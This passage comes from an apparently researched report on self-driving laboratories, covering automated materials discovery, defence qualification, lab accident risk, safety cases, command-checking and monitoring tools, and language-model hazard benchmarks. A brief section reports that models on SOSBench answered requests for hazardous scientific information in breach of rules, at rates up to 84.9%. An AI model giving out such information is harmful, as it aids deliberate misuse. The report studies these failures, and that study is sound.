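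The two sides were largely answering different questions. The correction supports the claim that a robotic laboratory can make a requested compound, or a closely related one, about 63% of the time. It doesn't show that any of those compounds was new to science, which was what made the original claim striking. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material that the laboratory has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. If the 2023 paper had done so, much of the argument might have been unnecessary.

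Researchers working without a self-driving laboratory run into the same difficulties. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients of 34 predicted compounds. Only four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, and ten formed disordered versions. The team had tried to exclude known compounds, but a later literature search found that three of its products had already been reported. One was in a standard crystal database, but the database the team had used for screening labelled it "theoretical".

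Success rates also depend heavily on the list of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of the 15 it tried. A laboratory could therefore raise its success rate by choosing easier compounds. The Florida team suggests an easy way to choose better targets, using a model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula. The model gave nine of the ten disordered products a risk above 50%, and all four new structures a risk of 20% or less.

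### Automated analysis since the dispute

Members of the A-Lab group have since built Dara, a program that looks for rival explanations of a pattern by searching through combinations of known crystals and reporting every one that fits well (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). They tested it on 20 products of A-Lab reactions. Dara accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns, a human expert in 16 and a widely used commercial program in 7. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so those two results are not independent. Accounting for every peak also does not guarantee a correct answer.

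Dara would help with one of the critics' complaints, that the A-Lab had not properly considered mixtures of known compounds. It does not resolve the most common complaint, because Fei and colleagues did not design it to determine which atoms occupy which places in a crystal. That still requires an expert and sometimes another kind of measurement.

Language-model agents are also starting to do refinements. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) presents one that looks at the fitted pattern to guide its work. *AutoXRD* (2026) tests several models on measured patterns and finds them much better at deciding whether to accept a finished refinement than at choosing the next step or carrying out the refinement. For now, they may be more useful for checking refinements done by conventional software than for replacing that software.

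A wrong identification matters more when software uses it to decide what to do next. The A-Lab's software tried a new recipe only when it judged that the last one had failed, so a false success would end the search for that compound. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" in this way, and recommends rigorous evaluation and complete provenance records.

### Acting on what happened

A laboratory agent also has to respond correctly when a physical step produces an unexpected result. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark released in November, tests this with a simulated robot arm and a balance. An object of unknown mass is already on the balance, and the robot has to reach a target total by adding one of four weights. If the balance reads 170 g and the target is 180 g, the robot should add the 10 g weight.

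Two of the systems were models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. After training on 180 demonstrations, one chose the correct weight in 20% of its 50 trials and the other in 18%. Picking one of the four weights at random would be correct 25% of the time. In the example above, one model added 100 g and the other 50 g. Both had learned to pick up a weight and place it on the balance, but not to use the reading to decide which weight to add.

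A system controlled by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten of its trials and completed eight. In the other two, weights slipped or fell. The system's main drawback was that it was slow, needing about 30 minutes of computing for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused while the model was working, but a real reaction would continue.

The test is small, and the GPT system faced different conditions from the other two, so the scores are not a fair ranking. But they show that a single success rate can mislead, because the first two models mostly needed to make better decisions, while the GPT system needed a better grip and a faster response. The DART testbed makes a related distinction by checking the robot's movement separately from the experiment's result. Ginkgo avoided much of the problem by having GPT-5 design the mixtures while conventional software ran the instruments.

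### What defence users need beyond a good result

A campaign usually ends with one or a few samples that scored well in one laboratory, but a military user needs thousands of parts that work after years in storage, in conditions the laboratory never reproduced. An optimiser works only towards the score it is given, so it will not favour a material that lasts or that a factory elsewhere can make unless the score includes those qualities.

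Repeatability is hard to judge from a single site, because every repeat shares the same furnace, suppliers and calibration errors. The Ginkgo results show how much a small change can matter even within one project. Smith and colleagues made the same mixtures in three kinds of container, using the same reaction volume:

| Mixture | Small tubes (g/L) | 96-well plates (g/L) | 384-well plates (g/L) |
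|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost per gram | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent across containers | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Highest yield in 96-well plates | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

The mixture that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield of the six finalists in both kinds of plate, probably because the containers let in different amounts of oxygen. The team also used one of the recipes to make 12 other proteins, but a standard test showed clear amounts of only six.

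An optimiser can favour materials that perform best only under exact conditions. Suppose material A scores 100 when the furnace is at exactly the right temperature but only 60 when it is 5 °C off, while material B scores 90 and 85 at those temperatures. If the campaign selects for the highest single score, it will choose A. In a factory whose furnace is 5 °C off half the time, A will average 80 and B 87.5. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each candidate on its average or worst result over the expected range of conditions, but that takes more experiments per candidate and makes the campaign look slower.

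Storage is harder to test because a seal or an adhesive may have to last ten years, and a result that late cannot guide the planner's next experiment. Laboratories often heat samples to age them faster. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C, so a sample stored at 60 °C would age about 16 times as fast as one at 20 °C. Ten years of ageing would then take seven and a half months, which is still far too slow for most closed loops. Heating also fails as a test if it causes a change that would never happen at room temperature. The planner can instead score materials on an early sign of ageing, but it may then find ones that suppress the sign without lasting any longer.

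Performance outside the tested range is uncertain. A planner that chooses tests by expected improvement concentrates on promising conditions, so it may collect little data on where a material fails. If every test takes place at room temperature, the surrogate model has no basis for predicting behaviour at −40 °C. Test speed can matter too. For the copper–titanium alloys at Johns Hopkins, ordinary hardness was a poor guide to behaviour under shock.

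To qualify, a part has to meet all of these requirements, not just the one the campaign optimised. Qualification also depends on a fixed recipe and production process, so a later change of supplier, furnace or composition may mean repeating some of the tests. This conflicts with how a self-driving laboratory normally works, because there is no stable product to qualify while the planner keeps adjusting the recipe.

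The same equipment could nonetheless do much of the follow-up testing. After the search, robots could make repeated batches of the best few candidates, vary each condition by the amount expected in a factory and send samples to a second site. They could also put some samples into storage at the start of the campaign, so that ageing data would be available while engineers were still working on production. Most of these runs would not improve the best score, so people would have to set aside part of the budget for them before the campaign began.

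## Which accidents can a self-driving laboratory cause or prevent?

A self-driving laboratory protects people mainly by keeping them away from the sample. *Safety Hazards in the Energetics Laboratory* (Taylor, 2019) reports that accidents in research on energetic materials are uncommon but often injure the hands and arms, which are closest to the material. It cites British tests which found that as little as 0.3 grams of explosive could cause significant injury at close range if something around it, such as glassware, broke into fragments. A robot arm that handles the sample behind a blast shield removes most of this danger.

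Safety engineers prefer measures that don't depend on people being careful. Their first choice is to remove the hazard or replace it with something safer. Their second is engineering controls, such as shields and fume hoods, followed by training and procedures, and finally protective clothing. Remote handling is an engineering control, and gloves are a poor substitute for it because standard glove tests do not represent a small explosion and thick gloves weaken the wearer's grip.

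Automation may also reduce human error. *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application* (2023), a review by Chinese ordnance researchers, attributes almost all accidents in one hazardous step of explosives manufacture to operators' mistakes. It recommends having fewer people on site, or none. This would not remove every mistake, because people would still write the programs and repair the machines. According to the review, people also still do some dangerous finishing work, such as filtering, by hand.

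A trained chemist can recognise the signs that a reaction is about to run out of control and act on them, as *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out. A person may notice a liquid darkening, a pump changing pitch or a smell of solvent without having planned to check for them. When no one is at the bench, the software has only its sensor readings, and a laboratory designed to measure film quality may have no sensor for smoke or vapour.

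Human senses are an unreliable safeguard, though. Some toxic gases have no smell, and anyone who smells a poison is already breathing it. People also get tired and distracted, which is partly why Tobias and Wahab think self-driving laboratories could make research substantially safer overall. For the most dangerous substances, keeping people at a distance is probably safer than having someone there to notice trouble, provided the laboratory has sensors for the likely faults.

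### How a fault leads to harm

A runaway reaction starts when a mixture gives off heat faster than its surroundings can remove it. Suppose coolant at 40 °C removes 1 watt for every degree that a vessel is warmer than the coolant, and the reaction in the vessel gives off 10 watts at 50 °C. Heating and cooling balance at that temperature. In many reactions the heat output roughly doubles with every 10 °C, while the cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference. At 55 °C the reaction gives off 14 watts and the coolant removes 15, so the vessel cools down again. At 70 °C the reaction gives off 40 watts and the coolant removes 30, so the vessel keeps getting hotter until the chemicals run out, the vessel bursts or someone intervenes.

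A thermometer that reads 15 °C too low, as in the earlier furnace example, could let this vessel heat past the point of no return without setting off an alarm. At a true temperature of 65 °C, the reaction gives off 28 watts and the coolant removes 25, so switching off the heater would no longer stop the temperature from rising.

Small vessels lose heat easily, so a reaction that is safe in a self-driving laboratory may overheat uncontrollably when a factory runs it in bulk. Tobias and Wahab note that the small quantities in these laboratories also limit the scale of most accidents. Explosives are a partial exception, as the 0.3-gram test shows. Living organisms are another, because a small release can multiply.

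Accidents with incompatible chemicals can begin with a labelling error. If someone swaps two bottles, every later command may look correct, but the robot will combine the wrong substances and may produce heat or toxic gas. Tobias and Wahab warn that such errors are harder to catch in a cloud laboratory, because the people who understand the experiment are somewhere else. Shared waste bottles create a similar risk, because software may check that each mixture is safe, but the bottle collects the remains of hundreds of mixtures that nobody has checked against one another.

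A dropped or badly capped vial is dangerous when the robot carries on working. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes mobile robots that carry samples between instruments, in one case for eight days with few interruptions. The robots' software generally treats each step as successful. Laser scanners stop the robots from hitting large obstacles but do not detect a vial, a contaminated glove or a spill on the floor. A robot could therefore drop a vial and drive on, leaving a toxic liquid to evaporate until someone walked in.

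One missing line of code can cause a collision. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues studied the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*. A powder dispenser there has a glass door that opens on command, and it has broken because programmers forgot the command. If they forget to have the robot collect a finished vial, the arm drives the next vial into it.

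Robot arms also differ in how they respond to a command they can't carry out. Suppose an arm has to travel from A to C by way of B to avoid an obstacle, and someone mistypes B as a point out of reach. One model that Wattoo and colleagues tested silently skipped impossible moves, so it would go straight from A to C and hit the obstacle. Another model stopped and reported an error.

Mobile robots bring lithium batteries into rooms that may contain flammable solvents. A small solvent fire can heat a battery until it burns or explodes. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that fires near these robots could be more severe for this reason. A battery can also fail while charging, perhaps at night when nobody is there.

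False alarms can be as harmful as missed ones, because each one interrupts an experiment and gives people a reason to disconnect the sensor, after which a real fault can go undetected. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, also at the University of British Columbia, told Wattoo and colleagues that they no longer used their safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms.

Orchestration software records each object's location and condition, but *Safe-SDL* notes that the real state can drift from the record while a command is running. In one test by Wattoo and colleagues, an arm failed to pick up a vial and the program continued without it, because the gripper had no sensor to detect that it was empty. In a real experiment, the next step might pour a chemical onto the equipment. Restarting after a power cut carries a similar risk, since software that has lost its record of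 a completed step may fill the same vessel twice.

Stopping everything is not always safe either. Wattoo and colleagues point out that an emergency stop could leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance where someone might bump into it. If a reaction needs cooling, cutting the power could make it run away.

The people at greatest risk are probably those who enter the robot's enclosure, or cell, to restock it or clear a jam. A robot that is waiting for a measurement looks much like one that is switched off. If the measurement finishes while a technician is reaching in, the next command may swing the arm into them. Disconnecting the power first prevents this, but it takes time and may ruin the experiments in progress, so technicians may be tempted to skip it.

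People who enter the cell to fix a fault may find a chemical hazard, because a failed run can leave a mixture that does not match its label. This matters especially in explosives research. An automated campaign of 1,000 samples might need only 20 visits to the cell, where manual work would mean handling samples 1,000 times. But if most of the 20 visits are to fix faults, people will approach the samples when their condition is least certain.

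### Risk per experiment and risk per year

A self-driving laboratory can make each experiment safer and still have more accidents, because it runs so many more experiments. The following comparison uses invented figures:

| | By hand | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments a year | 500 | 17,500 |
| Chance of an accident per experiment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected accidents a year | 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 0.35 (one in about 3 years) |
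| Share of accidents that injure someone | 50% | 5% |
| Expected injuries a year | 0.025 (one in 40 years) | 0.0175 (one in about 57 years) |

Each experiment in the self-driving laboratory is a fifth as likely to cause an accident, but the laboratory runs so many more experiments that accidents are seven times as frequent. Injuries are rarer because people are usually elsewhere. This would be an improvement if the accidents only broke glassware, but not if one of them could release a pathogen or spread fire to the rest of the building.

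The self-driving laboratory has more accidents only because it runs more experiments. If both laboratories ran 500 experiments a year, the self-driving one would average one accident every 100 years. A fair safety comparison should therefore give the risk per experiment, per year and per completed project.

The calculation also treats accidents as independent, which they often are not. A person who spills something usually notices before doing it again, but a robot that completes 50 experiments a day could repeat the same spill about 17 times in an eight-hour night. High throughput can also mean keeping more solvent, waste and finished samples in one room, which increases the amount of material that could burn in a fire.

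Running a laboratory continuously can leave too little time for maintenance. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 216 Fire in processing plant laboratory* describes a fire that destroyed an Australian laboratory after a panel in a fume cupboard ignited. The cupboard was in constant use, so the panel missed its scheduled maintenance, and its fire-retarding coating had worn away. Nobody was injured. The report does not describe a self-driving laboratory, but a laboratory that advertises round-the-clock operation has the same incentive to postpone maintenance.

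### Known incidents and missing records

The main published overview of the subject is *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), which appeared in Nature Reviews Chemistry in 2025. It compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies, and argues that safety should be a research priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. It warns of accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures.

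The incidents on public record are much less dramatic. The broken doors at the Hein Lab are among the clearest examples, and a researcher there also told Wattoo and colleagues about driving a robot arm into nearby equipment. There appears to be no published account of a serious injury caused by a self-driving laboratory. This is only weak evidence that these laboratories are safe, because few exist so far and most handle small amounts of fairly ordinary materials.

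Wattoo and colleagues also tested how much damage programming mistakes could do. A collaborator altered programs for experiments with cheap robot arms and mock equipment, making the kinds of changes an inexperienced programmer might make. Of the 16 changes, 6 could have broken expensive equipment, 6 could have damaged walls, mounting platforms or vial racks, 1 could have broken glassware, and 3 could have wasted chemicals. The collaborator typically changed only one or two lines of code. The test shows how easily a small mistake can cause damage, but not how often people make such mistakes. It also leaves out injuries, because the team's safety rules did not yet account for people near the robots.

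Robots have caused fires in other workplaces. Three robots collided and started a fire in a British grocery warehouse, according to Engadget's *A robot collision sparked a fire at the UK's top online grocer* (2021). CleanLink's *Hospital Ward Evacuated After Cleaning Robot Catches Fire* reports that a robot caught fire while charging at Singapore General Hospital. A sprinkler came on and nobody was hurt. Collisions and charging faults can therefore start fires, but these cases are little help in estimating how often this would happen in a laboratory, which has fewer robots and more flammable liquids.

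Accident records are poor even for ordinary laboratories. Taylor cites preliminary figures from the US Chemical Safety Board on 120 accidents at university laboratories since 2001, which caused 96 injuries and 3 deaths. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* reports more than 260 accidents in American chemical laboratories over the same period and says that no authoritative database of accidents and near misses exists. The two counts cover different kinds of laboratory, and neither includes the number of experiments performed, so they don't give an accident rate to compare with a self-driving laboratory's.

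Most of the 260 accidents caused casualties, which suggests that many minor ones are missing. UC Davis' *Lessons Learned*, for example, describes a laboratory fire that researchers put out without reporting it. University inspectors learned of it several months later, after finding a used fire extinguisher in the laboratory.

Self-driving laboratories could keep much better records, because their software already logs commands and many faults. But Wattoo and colleagues found no earlier research on their safety and no data to compare their own results with. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that studies report the error rate for each step, how the system failed and whether it recovered. Defence laboratories could do this for work with harmless test materials. Until more laboratories publish such figures, claims that automation makes research safer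 will rest mainly on the argument about distance.

### Do language models know what is dangerous?

A language-model agent that plans experiments needs to recognise hazards, and researchers have built several tests of this ability. One of them, LabSafety Bench, uses text and images to test models on laboratory hazards. *Safe-SDL* reports that models showed significant safety failures on it. The benchmark's leaderboard includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

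SOSBench measures whether models refuse requests for hazardous scientific information. DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that broke the rules in 84.9% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 50.3%, though newer models have since replaced both. The test is more relevant to deliberate misuse than to accidents, because a model that refuses every harmful request could still fail to detect an open bottle of solvent beside a hotplate.

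*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real laboratory work. Its 164 tasks are based on images of a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The tasks range from single movements to long procedures, and from harmless to so dangerous that the model should refuse. Each model had to answer multiple-choice questions, name and explain the hazards in its own words, and write a plan. The safety score is the average of ten measures of these written answers.

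| | Multiple-choice score (%) | Safety score (%) | Higher-risk tasks in which danger was underestimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant training | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model but underestimated the danger in about a third of the higher-risk tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the same multiple-choice score, yet their safety scores differed by almost ten points. These results describe the state of the art in early 2026 and may understate what current models can do, because the developers have since released stronger ones.

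Some of the gap between models and people may also come from the scoring. GPT-5.2 identified about 70% of the unsafe factors on the experts' lists, but only about 42% of the factors it named were on those lists. Some of the others may have been unnecessary warnings, which lower the score but are less dangerous than a missed hazard. Only half of its plans matched the experts' plans, although a different plan can still be safe. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the same plans an average of 86.6%, but Sun and colleagues consider such judges too lenient.

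Sun and colleagues examined which parts of the images influenced the models and found that the models gave much less weight to transparent glassware than to solid, high-contrast objects. Much of the danger in a chemistry laboratory is inside transparent glassware. Sharper images helped, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful than distant ones for judging detailed hazards, so better cameras might prevent some of the models' errors without any change to the models themselves.

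Even a perfect written answer would not show that a robot can act safely. A multiple-choice question lists the hazard among its options, whereas a robot has to find it in a cluttered scene. It must then choose the right response and carry it out without dropping or hitting anything. If it succeeded at each stage 90% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would get through all three only 73% of the time. The models in LABSHIELD never moved a robot, so the benchmark does not test the last stage.

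*SafeLab*, a simulated test that includes movement, scored five robot-control systems on whether they completed tasks and whether they did so safely. The tasks were handling liquids, operating instruments and rearranging glassware. For all three, the rate of safe completion was more than 30 percentage points below the overall completion rate. A laboratory that counted only completed tasks would therefore have recorded many unsafe runs as successes.

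Extra training that corrected the robots' movements raised the share of simulated runs that succeeded safely by 33 to 43 percentage points, so much of the problem seems fixable. The researchers also replayed 50 simulated runs on real equipment, and the simulation had correctly predicted whether the run was safe in 43 of them (86%). Seven errors in 50 runs is too many for a laboratory that handles explosives or nerve agents to rely on simulation alone.

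## How can a laboratory show that its system is safe enough to run?

Engineers in high-hazard industries often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes a claim about what will not happen, or how rarely it will happen, and under what conditions. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. For example, 500 successful daytime runs support a claim about overnight running only if they included the faults that could occur at night.

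Suppose a laboratory wants to leave a small heated reactor running overnight with nobody in the room. It claims that the chance of the reactor overheating and releasing its contents into the room is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planner cannot run a reaction outside the approved list | Control software rejects every command outside limits that people have set | Tests at and beyond each limit; a second engineer's check of the settings |
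| Overheating cuts the heater's power, whatever the software does | A separate thermostat has its own sensor and switch | Regular trip tests; wiring diagrams; failure records |
| If the mixture still keeps heating, it vents into a sealed treatment system | A relief device opens at a set pressure without power or software | Heat measurements for the worst permitted mixture; calculations of the vent size |
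| Nobody is near the reactor during a run | Opening the door stops the run | Tests of the door switch; access records |

The case should also list the changes that would make it invalid. A new solvent, a larger vessel or a repositioned temperature sensor could each undermine one of the four arguments, so each should trigger a review.

Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines acceptable risk as the risk that "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under this definition, an official is responsible for deciding whether the system is safe enough, and bases that decision on the safety case.

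### Setting limits and checking commands

*Safe-SDL* sets out a design that could supply much of the argument that a self-driving laboratory is safe enough to run. It starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely. The term comes from self-driving cars, where the conditions might be dry motorways in daylight. For a laboratory, the domain is a set of limits on temperatures, pressures, stocks of chemicals, robot positions and the order of steps. Each limit becomes a quantity that must not exceed zero, so a maximum of 80 °C becomes T − 80 ≤ 0, where T is the temperature in °C. The laboratory is inside its domain only while it satisfies every limit. Software can check these limits, but it could not reliably check an instruction such as "heat gently".

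The limits protect only what someone has thought to include. A limit on the reactor's temperature, for example, does not protect the waste bottle. *Safe-SDL* lists several kinds of incident in working laboratories, including heat surges, robot collisions and misidentified materials, and says they typically result from missing limits, missing sensors or poor checking of procedures. It gives no dates, places or numbers, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

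Each command then goes through a sequence modelled on database transactions, in which an operation either finishes completely or does not count:

1. Create: the planner submits the change it wants, with its reasons.
2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. Undergo: a digital twin simulates the whole change, because a limit may be broken on the way to a safe end point.
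4. Test: the software compares the simulated path with the limits.
5. Do: the machines carry out the command and stop if the readings depart too far from the simulation.

Finally, the software confirms that the real state matches the intended one and releases the equipment.

Unlike a database, which can reverse an incomplete transaction, a laboratory cannot unmix two liquids. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance, for every step, what the equipment should do if the step stops in the middle.

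*Safe-SDL* illustrates the sequence with a planner that issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The planner then generates a new command to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. The example shows the value of simulating first, but there are no figures for how often such a simulation would be wrong. The simulation needs a good model of how much heat the reaction gives off. Chemists have such models for well-studied reactions, but a laboratory looking for new materials will often lack one. *Safe-SDL* recommends assuming a large heat release in these cases, which would make the permitted experiments smaller or slower.

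Google's VERID, which Delley and colleagues say was modelled partly on *Safe-SDL*, uses a similar gate. VERID checks container volumes, clearances, shaking speeds and chemical compatibility, but the dye tests showed that it does not catch every problem that can occur with a liquid.

*Safe-SDL* recommends formal verification for the most critical software. A model-checking program examines every state that a mathematical model of the software can reach and confirms that none breaks a stated rule, such as "if an obstacle comes within the safety radius, the robot stops within the time limit". The number of states grows very quickly. Twenty on–off switches have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. The practical solution is to put the critical decisions into a small program that engineers can verify and leave the planner outside it. The sensor drivers and network connections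 usually remain outside too, so the verified program may follow its rules correctly but still act on a wrong reading.

### Editing a command only as far as safety requires

A simple cut-off acts when the temperature reaches the limit, by which time a hot heater may carry it further. A control barrier function acts earlier by slowing the system as it approaches the limit. It uses a safety margin, h, that is positive inside the limit and zero at it. The rule is that the margin may shrink no faster than a fixed fraction of itself:

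dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose the limit is 80 °C and α is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 80 − T, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 × (80 − T) degrees a minute. At 70 °C the margin is 10 degrees, which allows a rise of 1 °C a minute. If the planner's command is 3 °C a minute, the software reduces it to 1 °C a minute, the closest value that satisfies the rule. At 50 °C the rule allows 3 °C a minute, so the same command would pass unchanged. A system that always heated as fast as the rule allowed would go from 70 °C to 76.3 °C in ten minutes and to 79.5 °C in half an hour, and would never reach 80 °C.

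When several limits apply, the software looks for the command closest to the planner's request that satisfies all of them. Even a small edit to a command can greatly change an experiment, because a mixture heated at a third of the intended rate may turn into something else. The provenance record should therefore contain the edited command, and the planner should learn from it rather than from the original request.

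The guarantee fails if the laboratory lacks the means to obey the rule. Suppose the reaction heats itself by 0.5 °C a minute and there is no cooling:

| Temperature (°C) | Greatest permitted rise (°C per minute) | Rise left for the heater (°C per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 78 | 0.2 | None; the reaction alone breaks the rule |

Above 75 °C, no command can satisfy the rule, because the software has already switched off the heater and cannot adjust anything else. The temperature passes 80 °C ten minutes later. The problem starts well below 75 °C, since a vessel at 70 °C with its heater off will still reach the limit in 20 minutes if the reaction keeps going.

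By definition, a control barrier function requires a suitable command to exist in every permitted state, which rules out this case. Designers have to show that their equipment meets this condition, and here they would have to add cooling to meet it. If the reaction's heat output doubles with every 10 °C, cooling that removes 0.5 °C a minute would match self-heating of 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C but not the 0.7 °C a minute reached at 80 °C.

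A faulty sensor also invalidates the guarantee. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, it shows 77 °C when the vessel is at 80 °C. The software then calculates a margin of 3 °C, permits a further rise of 0.3 °C a minute and lets the true temperature approach 83 °C. Lowering the limit to 77 °C keeps the vessel from exceeding 80 °C if the error is never more than 3 °C, but a sensor that has come loose may be wrong by much more.

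*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a safety gate that operates separately from the planner, keeps running during waiting periods and blocks commands when a safety reading is invalid or out of date. The gate would catch a dead sensor but might miss one that steadily reads 3 °C low, because that reading is recent and plausible. A second sensor of a different type would be more likely to expose the error.

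Delays matter for the same reason. If the control computer allowed the vessel to heat by 1 °C a minute and then stopped responding for 15 minutes at 70 °C, the vessel would reach 85 °C. A heater that stays hot after losing power has a similar but smaller effect.

The proof holds only for the model, sensors and actuators that it assumes. In a safety case, it supports the claim that the vessel stays below 80 °C if the thermometer is accurate to within a stated error, the heater responds within a stated time and the cooling removes a stated amount of heat. The laboratory then has to use calibration records, response tests and cooling measurements to show that each condition is true and remains true as the equipment ages.

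### What tested monitors catch and miss

Limits on temperature and pressure do not cover a vial on the floor or a person who has collapsed. Researchers have built monitors for such hazards and have published test results for three of these monitors.

Chemist Eye, developed at the University of Liverpool, uses cameras and vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It checks for missing lab coats, possible accidents and overheating equipment, and can move mobile robots out of the way. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues report that it scored 97% at spotting hazards and 95% at deciding where to send the robots.

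Both figures come from the best of several configurations, tested on recorded data. The model that recognised possible accidents in 97% of images did so in only 50% when the researchers worded the question differently. The decision tests had about ten trials per configuration, and in the best configurations, software had already removed unsafe positions from the list of choices. Without a list, the models chose acceptable positions in only 2 to 4 of 10 accident trials and 3 to 6 of 10 fire trials, and sometimes moved robots closer to the danger. Most of the safety therefore came from the software filter. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions alone but show promise for alerting people. They tested two small models, and newer ones would probably do better.

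An error rate of 3% could also produce many false alarms when a monitor runs continuously. One check for an accident took 6.7 seconds, which would allow about 4,300 checks in an eight-hour shift. If the system wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary images as accidents, it would raise about 130 false alarms per shift. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these, but it would also delay the response to a real accident.

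PREVENT combines cameras with gas sensors on a mobile robot. When it classifies a hazard as unsafe, it stops the robot until a person gives permission to continue. Veeramani and colleagues tested it in 60 runs, half of them with a hazard such as a spill or broken glass, and it missed no hazards and raised no false alarms. Without PREVENT, the robot failed in every run with a hazard.

The sensors did less well on their own. In tests on the robot, the trained image models were right in 90% to 98% of cases and the gas sensors in 88% to 90%. The cameras tended to miss small transparent objects, and the gas sensors often gave low readings for one of the three solvents. Combining them helped because they have different weaknesses. The checks made journeys across the laboratory take about 8% longer and handling tasks 15% to 57% longer.

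The monitor caught all 30 hazards, which is encouraging, but 30 is too few to support a strong claim. A monitor that missed 1 hazard in 11 would still have about a 6% chance of passing the same test. The hazards were also of the kinds the researchers had used in training, and Veeramani and colleagues say that the models need further training for other tasks. The gas alarm was set for solvents of low to moderate danger. Nerve agents are lethal at much lower concentrations, so a laboratory that handled them would need a different detector and new tests.

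RABIT, the tool for laboratory robots, checks commands instead of watching the room. It holds a list of rules, such as "a robot arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed". Before each command it checks that the rules allow it, and afterwards it checks that the equipment is in the expected state. Wattoo and colleagues tried RABIT on the 16 faulty programs described earlier. It caught 8 at first, 12 after they improved it and 13 with a simulator, and it raised no false alarms. The 12 included all 6 errors that could have broken expensive equipment.

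The improved version was tested on the same errors that had guided the improvements, so its score of 13 out of 16 probably overstates how well it would handle new ones. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the score as the chance of catching an unsafe action in practice. The rules can also be wrong. A researcher spent about three hours describing the laboratory's equipment to RABIT, and correcting mistakes in that description, including a minus sign in place of a plus, took about four more hours.

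The missed cases matter more than the percentages because they are not random. RABIT missed the empty gripper described earlier because it had no sensor to detect it. It missed a collision between two arms because each arm used its own coordinates, and converting them to a shared system left an average error of 3 cm. Repeating the checks would have produced the same misses. For the same reason, a laboratory cannot simply multiply the miss rates of two monitors in its safety case. Two camera systems that each miss 3% of hazards will together miss 0.09% only if their failures are unrelated. The second system adds little if, for example, neither can detect clear glass.

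Some missed hazards can be prevented without better detection. Wattoo and colleagues let only one of the two arms move at a time, or put a virtual wall between them, so that the arms cannot collide as long as they move as commanded.

Writing automatic safety checks by hand for every laboratory is slow, so in *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce them from written safety rules. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that blocks the transfer of one into a container that already holds the other. In simulation, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of cases with the full system, compared with 39.5% when an untrained version of the model wrote the checks. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the system reproduced the exact condition to be checked only 23% of the time. A laboratory could use such a tool to draft its checks,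 but a person would have to review each one.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* recommends reporting four separate figures for a safety system: how often the laboratory breaks a limit, what share of dangerous actions the system blocks, how often it blocks safe ones, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a failure. The tests of PREVENT and RABIT concentrated on missed hazards and false alarms, but the time to reach a safe state could matter just as much for a fast reaction.

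### How the US military rates software

The US military's main standard for this kind of analysis is MIL-STD-882. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), and a May supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites version E. The standard covers equipment and infrastructure from design to disposal. Contractors have to follow it only when their contract requires it, so it would not automatically apply to every university laboratory with defence funding.

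Engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of the harm with its probability. This is difficult for software because it doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it may stay hidden until a particular input arrives. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's explanation that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner" as hardware reliability. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hazard.

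Slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, set out the steps. Engineers identify a hazard, decide how much control the software has over it and combine this with the severity to get a criticality index. An index of 1 demands the most analysis and testing:

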